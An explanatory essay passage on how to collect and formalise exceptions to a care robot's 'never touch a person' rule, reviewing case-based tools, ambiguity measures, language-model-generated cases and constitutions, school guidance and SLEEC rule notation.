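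A user who doubts a policy adds a case to it, labels whether the current wording allows the case, disallows it or leaves it unclear, and votes on whether the case ought to be allowed. Other members also vote, and see everyone else's votes only after casting their own. When the majority vote conflicts with the label, a yellow alert appears to show that the policy may need editing. If most voters are unsure, no alert appears, because the group has not yet worked out what it wants. Anyone who edits the policy then has to review the labels on its cases. For example, if the policy were "never touch a person" and Fall were a case, the label would be "disallow", and an alert would appear once most relatives had voted to let the robot help.

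Kuo and colleagues tested the system in two university courses, both taught by co-authors, where students wrote the rules for using generative AI in class. They randomly divided the 68 students into two groups within each course. One group used PolicyCraft, and the other used a version without case features, though students could still mention cases in discussion. After two days of writing and editing, the students voted on their own group's policies.

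| | Course 1, no case features | Course 1, PolicyCraft | Course 2, no case features | Course 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A policy had majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group. Entropy measures how divided a vote was, from 0 when everyone votes the same way to 1 when the group splits evenly. By this measure, the students who worked from cases agreed more.

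The percentages exaggerate the result in the second course, where the two groups produced eight and seven well-supported policies. PolicyCraft's users did better there mostly because they wrote fewer policies nobody wanted. The comparison also involved only four groups, whose members influenced one another. The students without case features had no access to the AI assistants that helped the others draft cases and wording, so the assistants may account for some of the difference.

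Kuo and colleagues have some evidence that the cases helped. Students using PolicyCraft rated it easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed, and 32 per cent of their edits and new policies addressed a case that somebody else had shared, compared with 19 per cent in the other groups. One policy allowed AI for brainstorming if the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". Another student added a case that should be allowed but that this wording would forbid. Others voted the same way, the alert appeared, and a third student rewrote the policy, which won majority support after more editing. People would presumably revise the touch rule in the same way in response to the Fall case.

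Students from outside the courses rated the finished policies without knowing how each set was made, and their scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Some found the PolicyCraft policies clearer about what was allowed. One called them "a little too comprehensive", and an instructor thought that several should be merged. People who collect exceptions case by case tend to accumulate many, and neither PolicyCraft nor a ripple-down tree prompts them to notice that the car and the staircase are the same exception.

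The same research group has since applied the idea to chatbots. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which members of an online community propose changes to a shared bot, discuss how it should behave in particular scenarios, and decide together whether to deploy the change. The software generates the scenarios, so it is an early example of collecting exceptions with model-written cases.

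### Which cases people see, and in what order

Frederick Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argued that having a real dispute in front of them can mislead judges, though common lawyers tend to think it helps them make better law. A judge's rule will also apply to later cases, and the judge is likely to take the case at hand for typical even when it is unusual. A manager who opens with Road could mislead the daughter in the same way. When she pictures her father in front of a car, "unless someone is in danger" sounds sensible, and she may not notice that it also lets the robot wrestle a resident away from a hot cup of tea.

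Ripple-down rules limit the harm a vivid case can do, because the case can only add a branch and cannot rewrite the general rule. The branch can still be too wide. In Richards's teaching example, an expert identifies a leopard by its black spots, but a spotted toad then fits the same rule. A later case corrects the mistake only if one turns up. PEIRS had a further protection because its cases came from the laboratory's ordinary work, so each kind appeared about as often as it really occurred. Invented cases for a robot come in whatever proportions the designer chooses, so it would help to include plenty of dull ones like Passer-by.

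Showing cases as often as they ordinarily occur causes the opposite problem, since a care home might run for years without a resident stepping in front of a car beside the robot. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues offer a partial answer called *prudence*. For each path through the tree, the system records the values that have occurred for every feature of a case. When a new case has a value outside that record, the system issues a warning and refers the case to an expert.

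They tested this on 21,822 thyroid cases, with a system that started empty and a simulated expert who corrected it. The system warned on 92 per cent of the cases it got wrong, and gave needless warnings on about 15 per cent of all cases. It did worse on the endings of board games, where a square matters only in combination with other squares, and failed to warn about 19 per cent of its errors in chess and 28 per cent in tic-tac-toe. In an earlier trial with a human expert, the system missed no errors but gave needless warnings on about 40 per cent of the cases.

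The board games show where a robot would be most vulnerable. The system checks features one at a time, so a robot that has separately seen residents in wheelchairs and residents near the stairs would give no warning when it first saw a resident in a wheelchair at the top of the stairs. It also can't flag an unusual feature that nobody has told it to record. A warning is useful only if somebody has time to answer it, and nobody does in Road. Prudence is more promising before the robot enters service, when the designer can pause a simulation of a resident in front of a car and telephone the daughter.

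Showing people cases can also stop them thinking of their own. Slamecka (1968), in *An Examination of Trace Storage in Free Recall*, had people learn lists of words and then gave some of them part of the list as a reminder. They recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who had no reminder. Psychologists call this *part-list cuing*. The effect may not carry over to safety rules, because people haven't just memorised the exceptions, but Bond and colleagues' finding that sample items helped people less than category names suggests it might. The daughter could be less likely to think of choking after seeing Road and Fall.

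The simplest precaution is to ask for her own list before showing her any cases. After that, with ripple-down rules she only has to judge and compare cases, so blocked recall matters less, as long as somebody else keeps supplying them. Blocked recall is a greater risk in PolicyCraft, because its users read other people's cases while trying to invent their own. In the study, 58 per cent of edits and new policies addressed a specific case, against 53 per cent without the case features. But only about 26 per cent addressed the student's own case, against 34 per cent without the features. Students who saw more cases may have thought of fewer themselves, although they may equally have preferred to work on what the group was already discussing.

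The order of the cases affects the tree even if the daughter's verdicts stay the same. If she had seen Refusal before Collapse, the system would have placed the rule about refusing ahead of the rule about breathing, and all six verdicts would have been the same. But suppose a resident falls, tells the robot to keep off, and stops breathing a minute later. With the original tree, the robot checks for breathing first and gives first aid, while with the reordered tree it checks for a refusal first and stands by. The daughter was never asked about this case, so the robot's response depends on the order in which she saw the others.

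Kang and colleagues tested the effect of case order by feeding a simulated expert's cases to the system in nine random sequences, again using chess, tic-tac-toe and thyroid data. Results seemed to vary more between sequences with the original form of the method than with a later form, in which a new rule has to differ from every stored case that could reach it, not just one. They ran no statistical tests on the difference. The later form also tries every exception at each level and can return several verdicts at once. For the resident who refused and then stopped breathing, it would return both "do not touch" and "give first aid". A robot cannot act on both, but the designer can see that there is a question to ask the family.

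The simulation does not test whether the order of cases changes the verdicts themselves, because the simulated expert gave the same verdict on a case whatever it had judged before.

### Forgotten exceptions and disputed ones

When relatives see Fall and some of them object to the touch rule, the designer needs to know whether they all left out the same exception or disagree about it. The designer can add an exception they all left out, but if they disagree, adding it overrules somebody. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) provides a calculation that helps, although it was designed to measure how ambiguous a text is.

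They ask each rater two questions about a policy and a case: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it? Let *q* be 1 if the rater answers yes to "permit" and 0 otherwise, and let *q′* be the same for "prohibit". The rater's judgment is

*x* = (*q* + 1 − *q′*) / 2

which is 1 for a clear "permitted", 0 for a clear "prohibited", and ½ for someone who says yes to both or no to both. If *x̄* is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

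*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

For each case, *d* runs from 0, when everyone gives the same clear answer, to 1, when the average answer is exactly one half. The policy's ambiguity is the average of *d* over all the cases.

On its own the measure would give the touch rule high marks. Everyone can see that "never touch a person" prohibits helping the resident in Fall, so *d* is 0, and a rule can be perfectly clear and still wrong. The calculation becomes useful for exceptions when one applies it a second time, to what the relatives want the robot to do, which is the distinction PolicyCraft draws between label and vote. This goes beyond what Dong and colleagues did. With ten relatives and invented answers, it might look like this:

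| Contact | Relatives who think the rule permits it | *d* for the rule | Relatives who want it allowed | *d* for their wishes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the resident back in Road | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | The rule lacks an exception that everyone accepts |
| Helping the resident up in Fall | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.96 | The relatives dispute the exception |
| A tray brushing a visitor's sleeve | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | The word "touch" is unclear |

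The measure also separates disagreement between people from individual indecision. Dong and colleagues show that *d* is the sum of two parts. One is four times the average of *x*(1 − *x*), which is above zero only if some raters are at ½. The other is four times the variance of *x* between raters. Suppose that on Fall four relatives want the robot to help, two do not, and four are undecided. The average is 0.6 and *d* is 0.96, the same as for a firm split of six to four, but 0.40 of it comes from the undecided relatives and 0.56 from differences between people. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and Zhang, who found that extra context reduced individual uncertainty and that deliberation reduced disagreement between people. The four undecided relatives may only need to know whether the robot can tell a bruise from a broken hip.

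A low score on the relatives' wishes does not prove that they had forgotten the exception, because they may have formed their view only when they saw the case. This matters less to the designer than to a psychologist, since an exception that everyone accepts on reflection belongs in the rule either way. The choice of raters matters more, because ten relatives could agree completely about Refusal while the man on the floor disagrees.

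Dong and colleagues tested the measure on 20 university speech policies, each judged by 30 American adults on 20 real controversies. A cheaper version that replaced the raters with language models correlated only moderately with the human scores, at 0.48, in that one domain. The researchers caution that scores are comparable only when the cases and raters are the same. Two wordings of the touch rule can therefore be compared on the six cases if the same people rate both, but a score of 0.3 can't be interpreted by itself. Averaging can also hide a problem. A dispute as sharp as the one over Fall adds only 0.16 to the six-case average if nobody disputes the other five, so anyone looking for exceptions should read the scores case by case.

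Dong and colleagues' results give relatives who can't settle Fall little reason to expect that a vaguer rule, such as "touch people only when appropriate", would bring them together. In four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment on political questions, strong agreement became rarer as statements grew more ambiguous, and opposition hardly changed. The scores came from simulated raters, and the results are only correlations.

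## Cases and questions written by language models

The daughter can judge only the cases that someone shows her. A pathology laboratory receives new reports every day, but care home residents rarely step in front of cars, and a designer who invents cases will miss some for much the same reasons that the daughter does. A language model can write a hundred situations involving a robot and a resident in a few minutes, and some will probably be new to both the designer and the family.

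The model's text is only a proposal. "Unless the resident is choking" becomes an exception to the touch rule when the daughter, or whoever else has authority over the rule, accepts it. Researchers published four methods of this kind between 2022 and 2025, and they generally measured the quality of the proposals better than their acceptance.

### Questions whose answers would change the verdict

One approach is to have the model generate questions about what the rule leaves out. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) builds on Delphi, an earlier model that labels a short description of an action as bad, OK or good. Delphi labels the action without information about the circumstances, so it would label offering someone a cup of coffee as acceptable even if that person were a toddler. ClarifyDelphi takes a description of a situation and generates one question about it.

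Pyatkin and colleagues started from the idea that a question is worth asking if different answers would lead to different verdicts. For each question the system produces in training, a second model writes two answers, one that should support the usual verdict and one that should count against it. Another model merges each answer with the original description, and Delphi gives the probability that each merged version is bad, OK or good. The training rewards questions for which the two sets of probabilities are far apart. The measure of distance is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average, then

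JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over the three labels. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

Delphi would presumably call the situation "a care robot takes hold of a resident's arm" bad. The table compares two questions about this situation, using invented probabilities.

| Question | Possible answer | Bad | OK | Good | Reward |
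|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What day of the week is it? | Sunday | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| | Tuesday | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | |
| What was the resident about to do? | Sit down to lunch | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| | Step in front of a car | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | |

For the second question, *M* is 0.425 for bad, 0.15 for OK and 0.425 for good. OK has the same probability after either answer, so it adds nothing, and the total of 0.58 comes from bad and good. The day of the week hardly shifts the probabilities, so that question scores almost nothing and the model learns not to ask it.

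In the finished system, the user supplies the circumstances and Delphi supplies the verdict. A designer collecting exceptions would instead need the model to supply the circumstances and a person to supply the verdict. The two possible answers to the second question describe two cases, an ordinary lunchtime and Road, and the designer can ask the daughter what the robot should do in each.

Pyatkin and colleagues used 500 situations to test whether people found the questions useful. They first discarded questions that at least two raters had marked as irrelevant or uninformative. For each remaining question, a rater gave a verdict on the situation, then reported whether they could think of an answer that would support the verdict and one that would reverse it. Raters could think of both for 44 per cent of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37 per cent for the best rival method, which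 always asked a "why" question. Since the raters had to come up with the answers themselves, a good question seems to work like the category names that helped Bond and colleagues' participants. However, it is easier to think of an answer that reverses a verdict than to agree to write that answer into a rule.

One rival method generated a batch of questions for each situation and picked the one with the greatest divergence. Answers to its questions reversed Delphi's verdict 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for ClarifyDelphi's. But raters could think of both kinds of answer for only 35 per cent of its questions. Choosing questions purely by their effect on Delphi therefore produced questions that were less useful to people, and Pyatkin and colleagues warn against relying too much on a model's output for this reason.

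### Circumstances that make an act acceptable

In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had a model write the circumstances directly, without a question first. The model receives an action, such as setting a fire, and an instruction to make it more or less acceptable, and returns a context and a reason. A barbecue makes the fire more acceptable, and a field of dry grass makes it less so because the fire is likely to burn out of control. Given "touching a person" and the instruction "more acceptable", such a model ought to produce something like Road or Collapse. The reason could also show a designer that the kerb and the top of the stairs belong under one exception.

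Rao and colleagues began with 212,000 contexts from GPT-3, an early large language model, but only about half of them were good. They paid people to label about 20,000 examples and trained a second model, the *critic*, to imitate those labels. They used the critic to filter the contexts and trained a smaller model on the 85,000 that remained. They then had the smaller model write more contexts, filtered these with the critic, removed paraphrases, and trained the model again on the rest. The final collection has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions, each with its reason. In a sample of 1,000, people judged 85.9 per cent of the contexts valid. The figure was slightly lower, 84.2 per cent, for contexts that make an act more acceptable, which are the ones that matter for a prohibition like the touch rule.

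The collection had passed a strict filter, so its quality overstates that of the model people would actually use. When the final model gave its single best context for an action, the critic approved 86 per cent, up from 53 per cent for GPT-3. People approved 71 per cent, up from 56 per cent. Training had improved the contexts, but by less than the critic's ratings suggested. A designer who uses one model to write cases for the care home and another to filter them should expect the second to approve too many, and should have a person check a sample.

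The daughter may not want an exception for every valid context. Raters counted a context as valid if it shifted the acceptability of the act even slightly in the intended direction. Nearly everyone would agree that touching someone is more acceptable if they are crying and need comfort, but the daughter may still not want a motorised arm around her father's shoulders.

If she asked the final model for ten circumstances in which touching would be more acceptable, she could expect about seven valid ones, of which five or six would differ in meaning. She can dismiss an absurd case in a few seconds. A sensible-sounding case that could never happen in this home may do more harm, because she might agree to an exception that loosens the rule and helps nobody. Developers have released much more capable models since 2023, so a current one would probably write fewer bad cases, but that is no reason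 to trust one model to grade another's work.

### An interview in place of a form

Ready-made cases don't adapt to what the daughter has already said. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people and base each question on their earlier answers, a method they call *generative active task elicitation*. GPT-4 wrote borderline cases for the person to judge in one version, asked yes-or-no questions in another, and asked open questions in a third. The 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

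The bread task is the closest to the touch rule, since "never steal" is also a short prohibition with unstated exceptions. When asked about someone taking bread from a large company to feed their family, one participant saw no problem, but added that stealing to get back at the company would be wrong. Another accepted stealing for a starving child, but not by a customer who had the money and found the shop closed, because breaking in would damage the shop. Both participants gave an exception and a limit on it within a few exchanges.

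After the interviews, participants judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the transcripts. The score depended on how much probability GPT-4 gave to the answer each person chose, and on how quickly that improved during the interview. This score comes closer than the others to measuring acceptance because it checks predictions against the person's own later judgments. On the bread task, GPT-4 predicted answers significantly better from interviews than with no information, but not significantly better than from a paragraph participants had written without help. With 20 to 30 people per method, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

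In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu, an unstated exception to the rule. On that topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with participants' written rules than with no rules. This may have been chance, or several people may have written rules they did not hold.

Researchers disagree about yes-or-no questions. Pyatkin and colleagues told the people who wrote their training questions to avoid them if possible, because "Do you intend to give it to a kid?" gives away the circumstance that matters. In Li and colleagues' experiment, yes-or-no interviews worked better than unaided writing on every topic, although the difference on bread was not significant. The daughter's questions should name the circumstance, since she may never think of choking by herself. But they should not also suggest the answer, as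 "You'd want it to help someone who was choking, wouldn't you?" does. It would be better to describe the resident and ask her to choose between "touch", "keep off" and "unsure". Putting Refusal soon after Fall would also show whether she was agreeing to everything. Since examples can block recall, the interview should begin by asking for her own list.

Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to a model changed people's views. For each test question, they compared the share of people who answered yes after an interview with the share among people who had only written a paragraph. The shares were close, which suggests that the interviews mostly drew out existing views. This evidence is weak, because the groups were small and the shares would also be close if the interviews had moved as many people toward yes as toward no.

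### Letting the model amend the rule

In all three of these methods, a person's view enters before anyone changes a rule. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had a model do the rewriting as well. A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that a designer puts at the start of the instructions to a robot's controlling model. Their amending process has three steps:

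1. Given a rule, a language model writes a situation in which following the rule gives a bad result.
2. The model writes an amendment that would handle the situation.
3. The process repeats until the model finds no more such situations.

Sermanet and colleagues take their example from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law of Robotics says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A robot that took the first half literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, since surgery involves cutting someone open. The amended law tells it to minimise harm instead. The language model decides both that the result was bad and how to repair it. People review the text only once it is finished, and Sermanet and colleagues say they should do so carefully before accepting it.

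To score a constitution, the researchers gave the model Gemini 1.5 Pro a series of instructions to a robot or person and asked whether each one broke the constitution's rules. They then counted how often its answers matched people's opinions on whether the instruction was undesirable. They repeated the test after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. Comparing the two scores shows how much of the guidance comes from the text and how much from the model.

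| Constitution | Rounds of amendment | Length in characters | Match with people, normal | Match with people, good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 rules written by a model | 0 | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| | 5 | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| | 10 | 66,803 | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 0 | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| | 5 | 806 | 83.3% | 53.4% | 68.3% |
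| | 10 | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |

The same amendment process improved the model-written rules and damaged Asimov's. Most of the damage appeared when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, perhaps because "minimise harm" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm, while "may not injure" needs less interpretation. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that longer and more specific constitutions hold up better under the swap, and the 32 rules had grown more than tenfold in length after five rounds. In the normal setting, the model matched people's opinions 83.6 per cent of the time with no constitution, though in reply to a differently worded question. The gain from amendment was therefore small in that setting, and after ten rounds Asimov's laws did slightly worse than no rules.

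The touch rule could end up like the First Law. Suppose the model first writes Collapse, and amends the rule to "never touch a person unless it is necessary to prevent serious harm". It then writes Fall, where the resident is in no great danger, and changes the exception to "unless touching them would on balance do them good". The rule now gives the right answer in Road, Fall and Collapse. But the robot would probably lift the man in Refusal, and in False claim it might well hold down a calm resident if it believed the visitor. The original rule gave the right answer in both of those cases.

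A ripple-down system would have caught this, because it rechecks every stored case before it accepts a new rule. The three-step amending loop has no such check, but a designer could add one by keeping the daughter's six verdicts and rejecting any wording that changes one of them. The designer should also have the model look for cases where the new wording permits too much. If the model looks only for cases where the rule is too strict, every amendment will loosen the rule.

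Review is a weak safeguard against wording like this because repeated amendment makes rules long and similar to one another. The best-scoring constitution, with 128 rules and ten rounds of amendment, matched people's opinions 84.3 per cent of the time on average and ran to about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel. A relative reviewing a text that long would probably miss a clause that would let a visitor's lie succeed.

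The same team used a version of the loop that seems safer for this purpose, because it changes the case but not the rule. To make their test questions harder, they had a model add one fact to a situation so that the right answer would change, and then repeat the step. In Fall, where the resident asks for help, the model might add that her leg is bent at an odd angle, and then that the room is filling with smoke. The daughter would judge each version, and the designer would learn where her exception stops.

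### Cases that no model proposes

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a second model is likely to miss many of the cases that the first one missed. Such a gap could stay hidden in Sermanet and colleagues' benchmark, where Gemini wrote both the rules and many of the test situations. For some tests it also drafted the answers, which people then checked. Some test questions came from the process of amending the rules. The researchers kept the material for writing rules separate from the material for testing them, but a kind of situation that Gemini never writes would be missing from both.

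Models can also inherit gaps from the people who supply their data. Most of the people who supplied ClarifyDelphi's questions and the judgments behind it lived in the United States, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that it represents mainly Western views. If a family has different customs about touching an elderly man, or about who may do it, the model might never generate a question about them. A designer can't fill the gap by having a model play the family, either. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play various invented people, it imitated human answers well on articles and email addresses but not on stealing bread.

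Records of real events are a better source. For part of their benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues started from accident reports collected by the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals, more than 338,000 of them for 2023 alone. A model turned each report into a situation just before the injury. Some types of injury are much more common than others, so the team also reweighted the results to make the situations more varied. A care home could do the same with its accident book, asking what a nearby robot should have done each time. The cases would at least be plausible, but the book would probably omit some, such as a man who refused help and got up safely by himself.

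### Keeping proposals and decisions apart

By the end of an interview, the designer may have dozens of cases. Some come from the daughter, some from the model, and some began as the model's suggestions and changed as the daughter talked. A simple record of where each case came from keeps the model's suggestions from entering the rule as if they were hers. The entries here are invented.

| Case the model proposed | Model's suggestion | Daughter's verdict | Result |
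|---|---|---|---|
| A resident is choking at lunch | Touch | Touch | Exception accepted |
| A resident is crying alone in the lounge | Touch, to comfort them | Do not touch | Exception rejected |
| A confused resident is pulling out a drip | Touch | Unsure, would ask a nurse | Undecided |
| A resident is drowning in the swimming pool | Touch | The home has no pool | Case discarded |

If a model then condenses her answers into a rule, that rule is another proposal. "Touch in medical emergencies" might seem to summarize fairly what she said about choking, but it also decides the drip case, which she left open. She would need to see the new wording next to the cases it decides.

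She might also accept an exception without thinking much about it, since agreeing to one that sounds reasonable takes little effort. To measure this, an experiment could ask relatives to write their own exceptions first, then have half of them judge cases written by a model and the other half judge the same number written by an experienced nurse. A month later, all the relatives would see the accepted exceptions again, without being told who had proposed them, and decide which to keep. The researchers would also include a few bad exceptions, such as letting the robot touch anyone who is in its way. If relatives accepted those as readily as the others, their agreement about choking would be very weak evidence that they had thought it through.

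## Writing the exceptions into the rule

Once the daughter has accepted some exceptions, somebody has to write them down in a form that a care worker or a robot can follow. The most direct way is to list them all in the rule, after the words "never touch a person, except". English schools already use a list of this kind.

### A list that ends in judgement

The list is in the Department for Education's *Restrictive interventions, including use of reasonable force, in schools* (2026), dated April. The Department advises schools not to have a "no contact" policy, which is the touch rule applied to teachers, because it can leave staff unable to step in and protect a pupil. It gives six examples of contact that is generally appropriate:

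- giving first aid
- guiding or escorting pupils, such as holding a child's hand on the way to assembly
- comforting a distressed pupil
- congratulating a pupil with a pat on the back or a handshake
- showing how to use a musical instrument
- demonstrating an exercise or technique in sport

School staff have a legal power to use reasonable force to stop pupils injuring themselves or others, committing an offence, damaging property or causing disorder. Reasonable force means no more force than necessary, for the shortest possible time.

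With pupils in place of residents, the first example covers Collapse and the legal power covers Road. Neither list mentions helping up a child who has fallen over, though few teachers would hesitate to do it. Fall therefore comes under the instruction after the six examples that staff should use their judgement. They should consider the school's policies, whether other adults are present, the pupil's age, and any other material factors, "including but not limited to" the pupil's special needs and whether something other than touch would do. Refusal and False claim also require judgement. A teacher has to work out whether a child on the ground who says "leave me alone" is hurt or only embarrassed.

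Even the advice against "no contact" policies allows exceptions, because the Department defines "should" as meaning that schools should follow the advice unless they have a good reason not to. This part of the document is also non-statutory. But using force to punish a pupil is illegal, whatever the reason. A school would probably refuse the daughter's request, since the Department tells schools to refuse parents who ask staff not to use reasonable force.

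The list can be short because trained adults read it. From six examples, they can tell what kind of contact the Department has in mind and work out that it includes picking up a five-year-old with a grazed knee. The robot's designer can't rely on the robot to do the same and has to spell out the other cases.

### One formula for the six cases

The designer could start with four yes-or-no conditions, each about a person within the robot's reach. *Traffic* is true when the person is stepping in front of a car, *fallen* when they have fallen, *asks* when they are asking the robot for help, and *breathing* when they are breathing. The touch rule with its exceptions is then:

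*always* (*touch* → (*traffic* ∨ (*fallen* ∧ *asks*) ∨ ¬*breathing*))

The robot touches a person only if that person is stepping in front of a car, has fallen and wants help, or is not breathing.

| Case | *traffic* | *fallen* | *asks* | *breathing* | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | no | no | no | yes | Forbidden |
| Road | yes | no | no | yes | Allowed |
| Fall | no | yes | yes | yes | Allowed |
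| Collapse | no | yes | no | no | Allowed |
| Refusal | no | yes | no | yes | Forbidden |
| False claim | no | no | no | yes | Forbidden |

The formula allows contact in the three cases that call for it and forbids it in the other three. But it only allows contact, so a robot that stands still while the car hits the resident satisfies it. Requiring the robot to act takes a second formula, with the arrow pointing the other way:

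*always* ((*traffic* ∨ (*fallen* ∧ *asks*) ∨ ¬*breathing*) → *touch*)

This is too strict about time, because the robot would already have to be touching the resident at the moment she asks for help. The designer would need to add a deadline.

Passer-by and False claim have identical rows. The formula has no condition for what a visitor reports, and this omission is useful because a visitor cannot change the verdict by lying.

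Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and the daughter's six cases cover five of them. The formula also covers the other eleven, which nobody has asked her about. It forbids contact in one, where a resident who has not fallen asks for an arm to get out of a chair, and she would probably want the robot to help. It allows contact in the other ten. Some of these are far-fetched, but in one a man has fallen in front of a car and has not asked for help. If he is telling the robot to keep off, the formula still allows contact, because *asks* is false whether he refuses or says nothing. Distinguishing refusal from silence takes a fifth condition, which doubles the combinations to 32.

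In general, *n* conditions give 2ⁿ combinations. Ten conditions give 1,024, which would take the daughter about 17 hours to judge at a minute each, and twenty give more than a million. If conditions never affected one another, she would need only 11 cases for ten conditions, one ordinary case and ten that each change a single condition. But conditions do affect one another, as *fallen* and *asks* do. Checking every pair as well would bring the total to 56 cases, but nobody knows in advance which groups of three or four will matter.

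### Objections to the single rule

In the 1980s Thomas Gordon, a computer scientist who studies legal reasoning, objected to writing exceptions into the rule they qualify. Legislators tend to put a general rule in one section of a statute and its exceptions in others, and to add more exceptions over time. A programmer who merges them ends up with a condition that matches no passage of the law, so it is hard for a lawyer to check and for anyone to update. The daughter would have the same trouble. She can read "help someone up if they have fallen and ask for help" and say whether she agrees. If she were shown the formula instead and later changed her mind about falls, the designer would have to find the part about falls, remove it and test the whole formula again.

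A merged rule also takes a lot of information to apply. To conclude that the robot must keep its distance, somebody has to rule out every exception, which includes confirming that the visitor walking past is breathing. Courts often avoid this burden by leaving it to the other side to raise an exception, as with the contracts Hart described.

Gordon's objection concerns how to organise the exceptions, a problem that a patient programmer could tolerate. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked whether the list can ever end, and called this the *qualification problem*. To state exactly when a boat will carry people across a river, one has to require that there are oars, that the oars fit the rowlocks, that the boat does not leak, and so on, and somebody can always think of another requirement. The daughter's list of exceptions can grow in the same way. The robot should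 give first aid to a resident who is not breathing, unless the resident has an order against resuscitation, unless a nurse has already started, unless the resident is lying on a live cable. McCarthy's remedy was to add a single condition, that nothing abnormal is going on, and to assume it is true until there is evidence against it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a complete rule is possible even in principle. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, quote the philosopher John Horty, who observes that nobody has ever produced a satisfactory rule with all its exceptions built in, and doubts that anyone could learn or use one. They contrast his view with that of Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who think a moral principle can refer to all the relevant known defeaters at once without naming them. A rule about touch in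 that style would be "never touch a person unless a defeater holds". It might be true, but the designer would still have to find out what the defeaters are.

Townsend and colleagues side with Horty, and then propose writing down as many exceptions as people can find.

### When, then, unless

Their proposal, the SLEEC process, is the best-developed method for writing exceptions into rules for robots, and it produces *SLEEC rules*. Researchers at the universities of York and Toronto, among others, have since built a small formal language for them, with software to check them. The basic form of a rule is:

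when *something happens* then *do this* unless *a condition holds* then *do that*

The first part names an event, such as a smoke alarm. The conditions are readings that the robot can take, such as whether a person consents. A response can have a deadline ("within 4 minutes"), which solves the timing problem in the second formula above. Putting "not" in front of a response forbids it. A writer can add several "unless" clauses, one after another.

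*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a rule with two exceptions, written for DAISY, a robot that assesses patients in hospital emergency departments. When the robot meets a patient of a certain religion, it must not examine them, unless the patient directs otherwise, unless there is a medical emergency. This is close to the touch rule, and it raises the question of what the robot should do when a patient is unconscious, which is an emergency but leaves the patient unable to give directions.

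The answer depends on how one groups the clauses. According to *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), when several conditions are true, the outermost one decides. In a plain list, that is the last one. If that clause has no response of its own, as here, the whole rule lapses, so the emergency is enough to lift the ban and DAISY may examine the patient.

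Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, nest each clause inside the one before it, so a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold. DAISY would therefore consider the emergency only after the patient had asked for an examination. An unconscious patient cannot ask, so the ban would still apply. They mention the other grouping in a footnote, as an alternative that could be analysed in the same way.

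The touch rule shows the same difference. Suppose the designer writes:

- when a person is near, then do not touch them
- unless they are stepping in front of a car, then hold them back
- unless they have fallen and ask for help, then help them up
- unless they are not breathing, then give first aid

| Case | Last true exception decides | Each exception sits inside the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Do not touch | Do not touch |
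| Road | Hold back | Hold back |
| Fall | Help up | **Do not touch** |
| Collapse | First aid | **Do not touch** |
| Refusal | Do not touch | Do not touch |
| False claim | Do not touch | Do not touch |

Under the second grouping, the robot would give first aid only to someone who was stepping in front of a car, had fallen, was asking for help and was not breathing, so this grouping gives the wrong result for Fall and Collapse.

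The first grouping fails on other rules. Suppose somebody writes "unless they have fallen, then help them up, unless they have a broken hip, then call a nurse", and means the second exception to apply only to people who have fallen. If the last true exception decides, the robot will call a nurse every time it passes a resident in bed recovering from a hip fracture. A ripple-down tree avoids the ambiguity because its indentation shows which rule each exception belongs to. A SLEEC writer who is aware of the ambiguity can avoid it by repeating the condition, as in "unless they have fallen and have a broken hip".

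### What "unless" commits the robot to

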